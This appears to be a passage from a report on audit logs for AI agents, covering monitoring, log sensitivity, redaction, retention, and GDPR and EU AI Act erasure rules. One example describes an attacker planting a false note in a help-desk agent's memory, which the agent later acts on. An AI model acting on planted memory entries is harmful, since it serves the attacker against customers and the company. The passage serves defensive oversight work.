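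The Australian Government also calls for continuous monitoring of agents for anomalies and drift (gradual changes in behaviour). The monitoring should cover changes in an agent's surroundings too, such as its authorisations, so that staff can switch to another process in time. When an agency retires an agent, it has to shut it down and secure its logs and data. Otherwise the old agent may keep its access, and its logs may remain on a server that nobody maintains.

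The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Auditability is the third of ten principles for managing risk in its companion report on agents. The report places it under design and development, next to least privilege and traceable identity, rather than under operation and monitoring. This is sensible because a company can retrieve a record of an approval only if its agent was built to keep one.

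Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is much more mature for some of the ten principles than for others, and that work on multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains is still at the research stage. They also conclude that no single actor can make agents trustworthy, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

### The log as a target

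A detailed trace can contain everything the agent read. For the help-desk agent, that includes customers' addresses, internal notes and the company's instructions, and sometimes a password or key pasted into a prompt. A log of every full prompt also holds many copies of the same details. An attacker who steals the log can get customers' details without breaking into the customer database.

One proposal is to classify each log at the level of the most sensitive data its agent can reach. The help-desk agent can open any customer's file, so its log would get the same protection as the customer database, even on a day when the agent handled only tracking numbers. This is cautious, but it makes sense for agents because nobody can predict which files the model will open or what it will copy into a tool call. If a company classified logs by their contents instead, it would have to inspect each one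 first and would store it without enough protection in the meantime.

When an agent has broad access, hardly anyone is allowed to read its log, perhaps not even the security analysts who are supposed to monitor the agent. The company can reduce this problem by narrowing the agent's access. If the agent could open only the current ticket's file and never see payment details, its log would need less protection.

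Companies have several ways to make a log less dangerous, and each can cost a later investigator something:

| Measure | How it protects people | What an investigator of the email may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software removes names, numbers or other sensitive text before storage | The internal note, or the customer number that shows the agent opened the wrong file |
| Separate storage | The trace holds only a reference to the text, which has tighter protection | All the text, if the reference breaks or someone deletes the second store |
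| Access limits | Only a few people can read the text | Time, because the analyst who gets an alert has to ask for permission |
| Shorter retention | Old text no longer exists for anyone to steal | The start of an attack that took weeks |

Redaction does the most permanent damage to a log, because the company has to decide what is sensitive before it knows what an investigation will need. Replacing each customer's number with its own consistent code does less damage, because an investigator can still see that the agent opened two different customers' files for one ticket, without learning who the customers are.

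Limiting who can read the logs preserves the most evidence, but it protects people only as long as the limits work. Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to have well-defined permissions for legitimate access. This also requires deciding before an incident who may read the logged text.

Log retention is hard to set for an agent with long-term memory, because investigators can trace a false memory to its source only if the logs outlast the memory. Suppose the help-desk agent keeps case notes for 90 days but the company deletes its logs after 30. An attacker plants a false note on 1 March, and the agent acts on it on 15 May. By then, the record of where the note came from has been gone for six weeks.

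### Erasing data from a log that nobody can change

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what companies can log and keep. Companies must collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, erase it when the person asks. Keeping a complete trace for years in case it proves useful conflicts with all three requirements.

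The amended EU AI Act states that data-protection law applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. That law overrides the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26 where it provides otherwise. The articles do not explain how a company should erase one person's data from a log designed to be unalterable.

The right to erasure has exceptions, for example where another law requires a company to keep the data or where the company needs it for a legal claim. The provider of a high-risk agent could cite Article 19 as such a law. The help-desk company's agent is probably outside the high-risk rules, so the company would need another reason, such as security. Once the customer has complained, a possible legal claim gives the company good grounds to keep the trace of that ticket, but not the traces of thousands of others in which nothing went wrong.

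Article 26 shows how deletion and record keeping can coexist. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded images generally need authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours later. If a judge or other authority refuses it, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use, but they must still document the use in the police file.

The amendments take a similar approach to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, that companies use to look for bias in AI systems. Companies must record why they needed the data, strictly control and document access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. They must not pass it to others. These rules show what lawmakers expect of a company that keeps sensitive data for a good reason, although they do not apply to agents' logs in general.

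Deleting an entry would break a hash-chained log, but a company can store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain, much as the sample software from Ojewale and colleagues does. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

The remaining hash can reveal short or predictable text. A four-digit customer number has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with the log could quickly hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and deletes it together with the text. But once the value is deleted, an auditor can no longer check a customer's copy of the email against the log.
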